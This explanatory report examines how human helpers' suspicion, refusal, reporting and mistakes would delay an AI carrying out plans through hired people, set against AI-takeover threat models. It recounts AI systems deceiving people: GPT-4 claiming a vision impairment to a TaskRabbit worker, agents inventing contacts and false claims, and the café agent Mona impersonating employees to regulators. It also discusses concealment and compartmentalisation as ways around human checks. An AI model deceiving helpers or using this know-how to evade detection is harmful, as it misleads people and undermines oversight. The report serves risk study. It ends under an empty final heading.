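# How suspicion, defection and error among human helpers delay an AI that acts through people

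## How an AI acts through people, and what counts as delay

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that runs as software can write messages, operate other programs and spend money from an account, but it needs a robot or a person to carry a box up a flight of stairs, and people are easier to find. An AI that acts through people gets them to do the parts of a plan that it cannot do itself by asking, paying, persuading or tricking them. Those people may wonder what the job is for, refuse it, tell someone about it, quit partway through or make mistakes, and any of these can delay the plan.

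The subject comes up mostly in arguments about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system needed people to carry out some step of a harmful plan, their doubts and mistakes might give others time to notice the plan and stop it. People disagree about how much time this would give and whether anyone would use it.

### Why software would need people

The obvious reason for an AI to act through people is that they can do physical work. Joshua Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on criminal law, points out that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) gains the abilities of the people it hires. They can drive, move things and talk to someone face to face. In Krook's example, an agent has a delivery worker check whether the food smells bad before taking it to the customer.

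An AI also needs people for legal reasons. It has no legal personhood, so somebody else's name has to go on a lease or a title deed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, stressed this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He imagines human allies who rent servers and buy property on an AI's behalf. On paper it all belongs to humans, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognize that an AI was involved. But Karnofsky also notes that an AI could do much without human allies. Customers can rent server time without appearing in person, and an AI could sign a contract digitally and wire the money if the other side were willing to deal. The need for people is therefore greatest when a transaction requires a face, an identity document or physical presence.

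AI systems already direct people in ordinary business. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, managed the employees of a San Francisco store and dismissed one of them. On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 and advertises more than 787,000 profiles, AI agents can hire people to inspect a storefront or collect a package. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) lists in-person verification among the jobs on offer. Much of the other work is whimsical. Krook quotes an agent's advertisement for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

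### Principals and helpers

The principal is the party whose goal the work serves. The word comes from the law of agency, in which a landlord is the principal and the estate agent acts for the landlord. When an AI faithfully passes on a user's errand, the user is the principal and the AI a go-between. When the AI departs from its instructions and pursues some aim of its own, the AI is the principal, and that is the case of most interest here. (Criminal lawyers use the word almost the other way round. For them the principal commits the act, and the person who planned or encouraged it is an accessory.)

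A helper, or intermediary, is a person who carries out a step for the principal. A witting helper knows the real purpose of the work, and an unwitting one does not. A helper who knows that the boss is an AI can still be unwitting, and a witting helper might share a plan's aim without ever learning that software drew it up.

Unwitting help is easy to arrange because ordinary gig workers already work with partial information. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs on RentAHuman and observed that workers see a description of the task but not its purpose. Workers also have no way to check who is asking. Ninety-nine of the jobs came through channels meant for software, yet the site's records labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human. Some of those labels may be right, since a person can also use a software channel.

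Compartmentalisation means telling each helper only what their own task requires. Krook gives the example of heist films, where sometimes only the mastermind knows the whole plan, and adds that the original plan fails in almost all of these films.

A helper's knowledge also affects their legal liability. Under the innocent agent principle, someone who unknowingly carries out part of someone else's crime is generally not held responsible for it, and Krook expects the liability of people hired by AI agents to depend on what they know in the same way. An unwitting helper who learns the truth therefore has a selfish reason to stop, in addition to any moral one.

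### What a helper can do with a request

Suspicion is a helper's belief that a request may not be what it seems. It has no effect on the principal until the helper acts on it. A suspicious helper may still do the job, and a helper with no suspicion may turn it down because of poor pay or bad weather. Helpers delay a plan through their behaviour, which can take six forms.

| Response | What the helper does | Direct cost to the plan |
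|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Carries out the step correctly | None beyond the time the work takes |
| Question | Asks about the purpose, the payer or the details before going on | Minutes, or longer if the answer does not satisfy |
| Refusal | Declines and tells nobody who could intervene | One retry |
| Report | Tells someone who can intervene, such as an employer, a platform or the police | Anything from nothing to the whole plan |
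| Defection | Agrees to help, then quits or works against the principal | The unfinished work and the search for a replacement; as much as a report if the helper also talks |
| Error | Tries to do the step and gets it wrong | The time until somebody notices, plus the repair |

Asking a question is the form of resistance that takes the least effort, and often the helper only needs an address. Questions can also be pointed. When OpenAI's model GPT-4 was being tested as a customer on the odd-job site TaskRabbit, a worker asked whether it was a robot. Software can reply within seconds, so most of the delay comes from the helper's own reading and thinking. If the answer is poor, the helper goes on to refuse the task or report it.

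A refusal leads to a retry, which is another attempt at the same step with the same helper or a different one. Retries look easy where labour is plentiful. The jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar collected had drawn a median of 29 applications each, so a principal whose first applicant backed out would usually have had others to turn to. But only 37 of the 303 jobs were marked as completed, and 35 of those listed no worker in any of their places, which suggests that the posters had simply closed them. These figures come from the month the site opened and may be a poor guide to a mature market, but they suggest that a large number of applications does not guarantee a large supply of willing and competent people.

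Retries also help less when everyone objects to the same thing. If one courier declines because of a flat tyre, the next will probably say yes, but if the request sounds wrong, the next may decline too. The principal then needs a workaround, a different route to the same result. A workaround generally takes longer than a retry because it may call for a new plan and new people.

A report reaches different people than a refusal does, and it raises exposure, the chance that someone able to stop the plan learns of it. It hinders the principal only if the recipient believes it, has the power to act and does so in time. Among people who saw something reportable, the reporting rate is the share who reported it. A plan might produce few reports because the people who noticed something kept quiet or because hardly anyone had anything to notice, and the two causes call for different remedies.

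Defection does more harm than refusal because it comes after the helper has agreed to help. By then the principal has spent time on briefing and perhaps money on wages, and the helper leaves with whatever they have learned, which is more if the helper was witting. An error comes from someone who is still trying to help. The delay it causes depends heavily on when it is found. Replacing a wrong part takes a few minutes if someone notices it at the counter, but may take a week if they notice it after assembly. Errors can also raise exposure, since a stranger may open a parcel left at the wrong door.

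### Delay, waiting and termination

In this report, delay means the extra time a step takes beyond what an eager, trusting and infallible helper would need. Much of the time a plan takes is ordinary waiting, which doesn't count as delay because even an ideal helper would have to sleep, sit in traffic or wait weeks for a ship to cross an ocean.

Suppose an AI wants a parcel moved across a city, an hour's drive, and offers the job to a courier at ten in the morning. The ideal courier would deliver it at eleven. This one asks what is in the parcel, gets a vague answer, thinks about it and declines at a quarter past ten. The AI does not find a second courier until noon, and the parcel arrives at one, a delay of two hours. The first courier's question and deliberation took fifteen minutes of that, and the search for a replacement took the rest. The hour's drive is ordinary waiting, because any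 courier would have needed it.

Suppose the first courier, still uneasy, phones the police at half past twelve. The officer might make a note and do nothing. The parcel then still arrives at one and the delay is still two hours, but someone with the power to intervene now knows a little. Or a patrol might stop the second courier and keep the parcel. If the AI can post a duplicate that arrives three days later, it has found a workaround and the delay has grown from hours to days. If there is no duplicate, or if the police trace the sender and have the system shut down, the plan is over.

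That last outcome is termination, meaning that no remaining retry or workaround would reach the goal. The same phone call led to no further delay, a long delay or termination, depending on what other people did and what the AI had in reserve. So a report should not always be counted as the end of a plan. Nor should it be counted as a somewhat slower refusal, because a refusal by itself seldom puts the whole plan at risk.

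Delays along a chain of steps add up, while the chances of completing each step multiply. If a task has ten consecutive steps, each with a two-hour delay and an independent 5% chance of termination, the total delay is twenty hours and the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The roughly 40% chance of termination is a larger obstacle than the delay, and an analyst who counted only the hours would miss it.

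When a plan has a deadline, a delay can end it. If the parcel had been meant for a boat that sailed at noon, the courier's refusal would have ended the plan even without a call to the police. At the other extreme, a principal may have no deadline. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky suggested that a hostile AI's best strategy might in many ways be to do nothing but behave well, wait, and let people hand it more and more control. A delay of two hours or two months would matter little to such an AI, but termination would still matter.

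### The dispute

Some writers expect the need for helpers to be a minor obstacle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose broad abilities far exceed those of humans. The AGI bribes or persuades "some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to do one short laboratory job, and needs no human help after that. Karnofsky argues that a very large number of AIs with roughly human skills could recruit allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge.

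Others reply that reliance on people slows an AI and exposes it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018) that without human cooperation an AGI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a reply to Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, argues that building advanced technology takes so much specialised equipment and human talent that it would be hard to keep secret. It adds that an AI with a human front man would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal, and that governments can freeze the money it pays with. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, names four capabilities an AI would need to cause human extinction. One is the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough. Vermeer thinks someone could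 plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

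## What happened when AI systems hired people

AI systems have been hiring and recruiting people in public tests since 2023. Most of those people did what the AI asked, some after asking a question or two. Much of the delay came from the AI's own mistakes or from how the researchers had set up the tests.

### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

The best-known case dates from shortly before the release of GPT-4. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR, was checking how well an early version of the model could operate on its own on the internet. OpenAI published an excerpt from one test, which led to a mostly inaccurate story in which GPT-4 runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep software out), thinks of hiring a person to solve it, lies when the person asks whether it is a robot, and gets through. The model did lie, but the transcript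 in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* contradicts most of the rest.

The agent's instructions already included hiring a human to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card with $250 on it. The agent had no working browser, so a researcher typed what it wrote, clicked where it specified and described the screen to it in text. The agent offered $20 for a job of less than an hour and booked a worker for 9:30 that evening, but the worker got in touch at 7:12 and started straight away.

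| Time (p.m.) | Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7:12–7:13 | 1 | The worker says hello and asks whose email address to use |
| 7:13–7:22 | 9 | The worker waits for an answer |
| 7:22–7:28 | 6 | The worker creates the account |
| 7:28–7:54 | 26 | The agent tries to log in, meets a CAPTCHA and, after a researcher's hint, asks the worker for more help |
| 7:54–8:02 | 8 | The agent waits for the worker to agree |
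| 8:02–8:08 | 6 | The agent sends a picture of the CAPTCHA and the worker solves it |
| 8:08–8:14 | 6 | The worker asks at 8:09 whether the agent is a robot, receives an excuse and a second picture, and solves that one too |

The agent and the researcher who operated its browser took about 35 of these 62 minutes, and the worker alone took about 14. An agent that could operate a browser itself would have greatly reduced the 35 minutes but hardly changed the worker's 14.

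A researcher gave the hint when the agent could not log in to its new account. The agent had proposed handing the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it, and the researcher replaced that reasoning with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker had by then closed the job and asked for a review, so the 7:54 request was for an extra favour. The worker asked the robot question, with a laughing emoji, only after creating the account and solving the first puzzle.

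GPT-4 produced the lie without help. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The second answer arrived five minutes after the question, about as quickly as the first, so the worker's suspicion can have delayed the agent by a minute or two at most. Nobody knows whether the worker believed the excuse or went along with it despite doubts, as people often do.

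The login still failed, because the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the agent submitted the answer. Before going back to the website, the agent had given the worker five stars, a kind review and a 10% tip, which added to the delay. ARC Evals considered it plausible that having a human in the loop had made the process too slow. The researcher did not want to press the worker further and ended the test.

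The helper in this test was friendly, competent and earlier than the booking required, but was still perhaps too slow for a step with a time limit of minutes. The test is outdated as evidence about AI, since GPT-4 at that stage couldn't see pictures or click buttons. The human timings are probably still relevant, because people take about as long to answer a message as they did in 2023.

### Volunteers and strangers

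AI Village is a public project that gives AI models from several companies a computer each, internet access and a shared group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. Between April and December 2025 it ran 19 models on 16 goals, several of which needed people.

For one project, the agents in AI Village wrote an interactive story and organised a live performance of it in Dolores Park, San Francisco, which 23 people attended. Humans could still join the agents' chat at that stage, and they helped. Later, with the chat closed, the agents designed an experiment, but forgot to include a control group, and recruited 39 people to take part. Both projects show that an AI can get people to turn up for something. But many of those who responded to the agents' projects were viewers of AI Village, who knew they were dealing with AI and liked the idea. An AI that asked people to run an unexplained errand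 could not count on the same goodwill.

The agents lost most of their time before any helper was involved. While they were planning the event, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list was real, and each wasted more than eight hours as a result. During two later projects, Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to promote the group's work. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up the other addresses. Most of the emails also contained false claims, for instance about partnerships with charities. Since most of the messages reached no one, a low response to such a campaign would not show that people were cautious.

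The messages that did arrive caused some trouble. Asked to perform acts of kindness over the holidays, the agents sent strangers thank-you emails, which were harmless but which some recipients regarded as spam. One recipient, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who mentions the incident while complaining about a later experiment in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). AI Village responded by instructing its agents not to send people unsolicited messages, which closed off a whole kind of action. The complaints had this effect partly because the people running the agents were easy to find and cared what others thought of the project.

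The organisers also caught problems that participants may never have noticed. For example, they stepped in during the experiment to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. The agents apparently had not meant to deceive anyone, and participants would have had little reason to doubt them.

AI Village describes its results as "existence proofs", meaning they show that something can happen, though another run might go quite differently. Each model ran as a single copy with one accumulated memory, so an early mishap could affect its behaviour for months. The models also improved over the year. The spring models often invented contacts or gave up, while the winter models mostly kept to the task.

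### A shop in San Francisco

The longest record of an AI directing paid staff comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop, Andon Market, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Perrigo's TIME report about the dismissal of an employee concerns this shop. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email and phone.

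Luna advertised the jobs itself and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always mention that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. It said that disclosing this in a job listing would "likely deter good applicants". That prediction may be right, but nobody tested it by advertising the same job with and without the disclosure.

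Andon Labs is the legal employer of those who took the job, and Fortune (2026) notes that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protection. One of them told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports, second-hand, that employees described answering to an AI as "nauseating" and "disgusting". These remarks are anecdotes from a very small staff, but they suggest that people can find an AI boss repellent and still turn up for work, at least when a human company pays their wages.

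One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna took months to act. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which the humans reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

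Accounts differ on what Luna did in the meantime. The Next Web reports that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese article on Andon Labs' experiments, reports that the shop's staff arrived late 27 times and that Luna gave no formal warning. Both could be right if Luna's warnings were informal. Huxiu adds that Luna proposed the dismissal only after people told it that a formal warning had already been given.

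Lateness is hard to classify as a response to a request. The worker had not refused or quit, and did the shift after arriving, but the shop still lost time. Huxiu describes one occasion when an employee announced a half-hour delay and then went silent, and the shop opened an hour and a half late. Luna told the employee to take it easy and stay safe. Helpers have little reason to avoid such delays if their manager never follows up, and an AI that can't walk into the shop has to rely on messages that they may ignore.

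The same employee seems to have tested the limits in other ways. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports a very small defection, in which Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Staff at Anthropic had done something similar to an earlier Andon Labs agent, which ran a shop in the company's lunchroom, when they talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Helpers who find that an AI is easy to take advantage of may stay in the job and use it for their own benefit.

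When looking for a replacement, Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the scheduled interview and whose CV was muddled. Huxiu reports that in 21 simulated tests, two thirds of the AI models took such a CV as a sign of experience. Switching to a new helper saves little time if the AI chooses badly.

Luna caused other problems at the shop by itself. It lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in. The Next Web reports that this happened the day after opening, while SFist (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day itself. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently after making a mistake with a list of locations. The moon on the mural it commissioned differs slightly from the moon on the merchandise because Luna could not reproduce its own logo.

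On another day the shop stayed closed because Luna was generous with time off. An employee had asked for the day off to attend a friend's graduation, and no colleague could take the shift. The employee then offered to work after all, but Luna insisted on the day off. Luna also agreed to let someone who was saving for a car work every day in May. This would have broken local labour law, and the researchers had to intervene.

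In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. A willing, trusting employee who made no mistakes would have been no faster, so none of the delay counts as caused by a helper, although it would have been easy for an outsider to blame the employee.

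### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second business is a café managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona had worked out on its own that it needed people to make the coffee. Mona then advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed and interviewed them by phone. Recruitment seems to have gone smoothly, perhaps helped by the pay. Huxiu reports that Mona offered one candidate more than they had asked for.

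The baristas resisted mainly by pointing out mistakes. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff explained that they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Willison quotes these details from Andon Labs' own account.

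Helpers who know the work better than the principal does can save it time by objecting to a plan, provided they want the work to succeed. If the baristas had trusted the AI completely, they would have put the eggs in the oven, and someone would have had to clean it. The baristas kept working, but they also displayed their manager's blunders in the Hall of Shame, where anyone who came in could see them. This was a joke in a café, but if the AI had been trying to hide something, the same habit would have made it more likely to be found out.

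Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The barista is human*, that Mona sometimes missed the bakeries' daily order deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory. Once old orders drop out of the text Mona can process at once, it loses track of what it has bought. Mona also messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

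People outside the café had to deal with Mona too. It applied to the police for a permit to put tables on the pavement and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, which was a routine refusal, and Mona eventually got the permit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports, more seriously, that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Mona also often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. Willison objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a human should approve any outgoing action that affects other people. That rule would slow an AI down considerably, though the delay would come from its overseers rather than its helpers.

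In the published accounts of both businesses, the AI managers caused far more trouble than the staff did, but the real difference may be smaller. Andon Labs exists to find and report the ways AI agents fail, and journalists are more likely to cover an AI manager's strange mistakes than a barista's routine ones, such as burning the milk. The lateness at the shop became news only because it ended in a dismissal.

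### The marketplace in February 2026

On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 publicly visible listings on RentAHuman. Of these, 168 were still open, 50 (16.5%) had been cancelled, 39 had a worker assigned, 37 (12.2%) counted as completed and 9 were partly filled. Many sought more than one worker. Together, the listings offered 12,049 places, of which workers had filled 295 (about 2.4%).

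The paper's text gives 97.4% as the share of listings that were filled or partly filled. This must be a slip, because 97.4% is 295 filled places divided by 303 listings. In the paper's own breakdown by status, only 85 listings were assigned, completed or partly filled, even counting the completed ones without a worker. Anyone relying on the erroneous figure would conclude that nearly every request found a taker within days, and so overestimate how easily an AI could find helpers.

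Some listings offered hundreds of places for the same trivial online task, which inflates the total behind the 2.4% figure. Nine listings account for 194 of the 295 filled places. More than half of the listings were still open and may have found workers later.

A shortage of applicants apparently did not hold the market back. The listings drew 50,953 applications, about four for every place on offer and more than 170 for every place filled. People applied even though the median pay was $25 and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10. The posters may have found the applicants unsuitable, lost interest, or never meant to hire anyone (two listings offered around a million dollars and were evidently jokes). One of the two researchers applied for a small job following a public Instagram page, did it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid.

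Applying takes a worker almost no effort, and about two thirds of the listings came through the ordinary website, where the poster may well have been a person. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how applicants would respond to an AI agent.

### Too few cases for rates

These episodes can't be used to estimate how often helpers report suspicious jobs, because hardly any of the helpers saw anything worth reporting. They poured coffee, minded a shop or listened to a story in a park. The TaskRabbit worker had more reason than most to be suspicious, because an unseen customer kept sending CAPTCHAs. But the transcript stops at the end of the job, so it is unknown whether the worker mentioned this to TaskRabbit afterwards.

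The cases are also a poor guide to harmful requests. The shop and café staff were backed by a company and had nothing to feel guilty about, so their willingness probably overstates how readily people would help with something that looked wrong. The AI's clumsiness, on the other hand, makes the cases overstate the delay a more capable system would face. Such a system would lose fewer rotas and invent fewer addresses, so people would cause a larger share of whatever delay remained. Researchers have studied the size of that share mostly in cases where people both made and received the requests.

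## Suspicion and refusal

Before refusing a dubious request, a helper usually has to notice that something is odd. They may then ask about it and decide what to do with the answer. The TaskRabbit worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, received a false answer and solved the CAPTCHA. Experiments going back to the 1960s suggest that this is ordinary behaviour. Many people notice nothing, many who notice don't ask, and many who have good reason to decline still go ahead.

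### Noticing a lie

*Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary by Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, the thought that a statement might be false does not come to mind. Levine considers this a sensible habit, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work if listeners doubted everything. However, it lets an occasional liar go undetected. The habit is also hard to break. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, published in 1990, even participants whom the researchers had deliberately made suspicious leaned towards belief.

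If the theory is right, an unwitting helper will usually not consider whether a dull request is a trick unless something prompts the thought, such as a strange detail, a warning from a friend or a story in the news.

People are poor at spotting lies even when they are looking for them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. People who read a transcript did about as well as people who could hear the speaker, so a helper who deals with a client only by message is probably at little disadvantage.

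In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. Making workers more alert may therefore make them doubt more honest clients too. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs rested on a lie, and workers judged clients as these judges judged speakers, they would doubt about 5 of the 10 dishonest clients and about 386 of the 990 honest ones. Workers could not earn a living that way, so those who want to keep their clients have to be far more trusting and will miss more lies.

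The 54% figure is an imperfect guide to how well helpers would detect lies. The judges in these experiments met a stranger briefly and could not check anything, whereas a courier can look up an address or notice that the sender's company doesn't exist. Levine also thinks that demeanour is a poor guide to whether someone is lying and that there are better ways to avoid being fooled. On the other hand, the judges knew that some of the statements were lies, and a helper usually has no such warning.

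### Noticing an AI

A helper might also notice that the client is software. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested how well people can do this by text. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator spent up to five minutes messaging a person and an AI at the same time, then decided which was the person. The researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they did worse than chance. When the model had no persona, they picked it only 36% of the time.

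The interrogators also mistook ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. They knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to find it.

Two other tests had results more favourable to people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), human judges told AI from human with 72% accuracy, and larger models were no harder to spot than smaller ones. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that converse by voice, no system passed, but judges recognised human conversations as human only 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Judges who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for those who knew it least, whereas Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from using chatbots often. All three tests predate the strongest models of late 2026. The persona also changed GPT-4.5's results so much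 that a system's score probably depends as much on its instructions as on its ability.

People seem to recognise an AI easily when it isn't posing as a person. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed policy questions with a chatbot, and 98% of those who saw no AI label still said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the same group also said they had seen a label, which suggests that they had taken it for granted that they were talking to an AI and misremembered seeing a label as a result.

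A helper can recognise that a client is an AI without suspecting it of anything. The staff at Andon Market knew that their manager was software and still came to work, though they were sometimes late. As more businesses use AI to deal with workers, helpers will probably learn less about whether a job is legitimate from discovering that the client is an AI.

### Asking

*RealityTest* (2026) studied how people question AI systems about their identity. Of 503 British adults, 62.6% recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with a machine, mostly while talking to customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries a series of imagined conversations and asked them to write or speak what they would say next in each one to find out whether the other party was an AI.

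Only 31% of the replies asked the question directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life or background, 11% set a task that a machine might fail, and 3% tried a trick, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. The remaining 37% contained no clear attempt to find out. Some of these participants had misunderstood the exercise, while others looked for confirmation elsewhere or wanted to end the conversation. Jones and Bergen's interrogators similarly made small talk in 61% of games and asked outright whether their partner was human in 19%.

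Direct questions were least common in the scenarios about scams and other deception, where the answer would have mattered most. The researchers suggest that people on a dating site hold back because the question would offend a real match. A worker may likewise worry about offending an honest paying client.

A direct question may not get a truthful reply either. *RealityTest* put direct questions to 17 text models, which clearly identified themselves as AIs between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. A single instruction to conceal that they were AIs brought even the best models below 30%.

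What people do after an answer is easier to see in a setting where the suspicion was wrong. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with a crisis helpline in India, where all the counsellors were human. In 1.5% of the conversations the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Common triggers were unanswered questions and replies that seemed repetitive or impersonal. (Some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that opened many of the chats.)

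In 975 cases the counsellor reassured the client. The reassurance was true, but the client had only the counsellor's word for it. Even so, about 55% of these clients became less suspicious, and another 28% moved on to something else. In the other 182 cases the counsellor steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, and 52% of those clients kept pressing, left or became frustrated.

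People in a crisis badly want the conversation to continue, so they may be easier to reassure than a worker who can take another job. The pattern still fits what happened on TaskRabbit.

### A robot at the door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a study involving a robot and a box of cookies, gives the clearest demonstration that suspicion need not lead to refusal. In March 2016, the researchers placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard student residences, where the doors opened only with a card, and had it ask passers-by to let it in. The buildings had signs against letting strangers follow residents inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its words from a short script.

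In one version of the test, the robot carried cookies and the logo of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. For comparison, the researchers put the plain robot inside a residence and had it ask to leave.

| The robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
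| To enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The 19% is weak evidence that people on their own were careful about security. Most of them also ignored the robot when it needed help to leave, which should have worried them much less, and the difference between 19% and 40% was too small to be statistically significant in so few trials. Many of those who met the plain robot at the entrance said they couldn't tell what it was for. They seem to have walked past because it was strange and they saw no purpose in helping it. Nobody gave that reason when the robot had cookies, although the cookies didn't show that it was allowed in.

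In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned, either on the spot or in an interview afterwards, that the robot might be a bomb. People helped the robot in 13 of those 15 trials, compared with 51% of the others. This doesn't show that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078) and some people may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked whether they had had any concerns. Even so, several students apparently considered that the robot might be a bomb and still let it into their own home.

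Booth and colleagues suggest that these students may have assumed someone else would deal with it, since the residences had guards and staff, though none of the students gave this as a reason. The researchers also suspect that people in groups kept their doubts to themselves. Most groups didn't discuss whether to help, and many treated the robot as entertainment. One participant admitted letting it in only for a Snapchat video.

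A few people challenged or avoided the robot. In one group, somebody asked whether it had a card, but the group let it in after it repeated its request. Harvard's engineering school reported that Booth was troubled that only one person had stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter. Another student backed away and used a different door about 20 metres away. One shouted for a security guard and ran to him. The guard, who knew about the experiment, let both the student and the robot inside.

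The participants were mostly students at one university, and a talking robot was a novelty in 2016. They might have been warier of a human stranger, or of a robot at an airport. But the experiment recorded what people did at a real door, and too few studies in this field observe real behavior.

### Nurses and an overdose

The robot had no authority over anyone. In a study published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested how helpers respond to someone they are used to obeying. An unknown "doctor" telephoned nurses on hospital wards and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose shown on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules did not allow such orders by phone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give the drug (a harmless substitute) before a researcher stopped them.

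These nurses failed to refuse for at least two reasons. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a teaching article, reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the excessive dose but assumed that anything a doctor ordered must be safe, while the others had not noticed it. A larger warning on the label might have helped the nurses who missed the dose, but it would have done little for those who read the label and trusted the doctor more.

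In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with nurses who knew the drug and could talk to their colleagues as they would on a normal shift, and most did not comply. Simply Psychology explains that a nurse who knew what an overdose would do could justify a refusal more easily. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, attributes the refusals to the chance to discuss the decision with others. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them because Rank and Jacobson made both changes at once. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the two experiments.

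Having other people around seems to have made the nurses more likely to refuse and the Harvard students less likely. The nurses' colleagues knew about drugs and shared responsibility for the patients, whereas the students' friends knew no more about the robot than they did and often found it funny. If that explains the difference, consulting someone makes refusal more likely when that person has relevant knowledge and something at stake. A helper whose work is compartmentalised may have no such colleague, because nobody nearby knows any more about the job.

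### What people expect themselves to do

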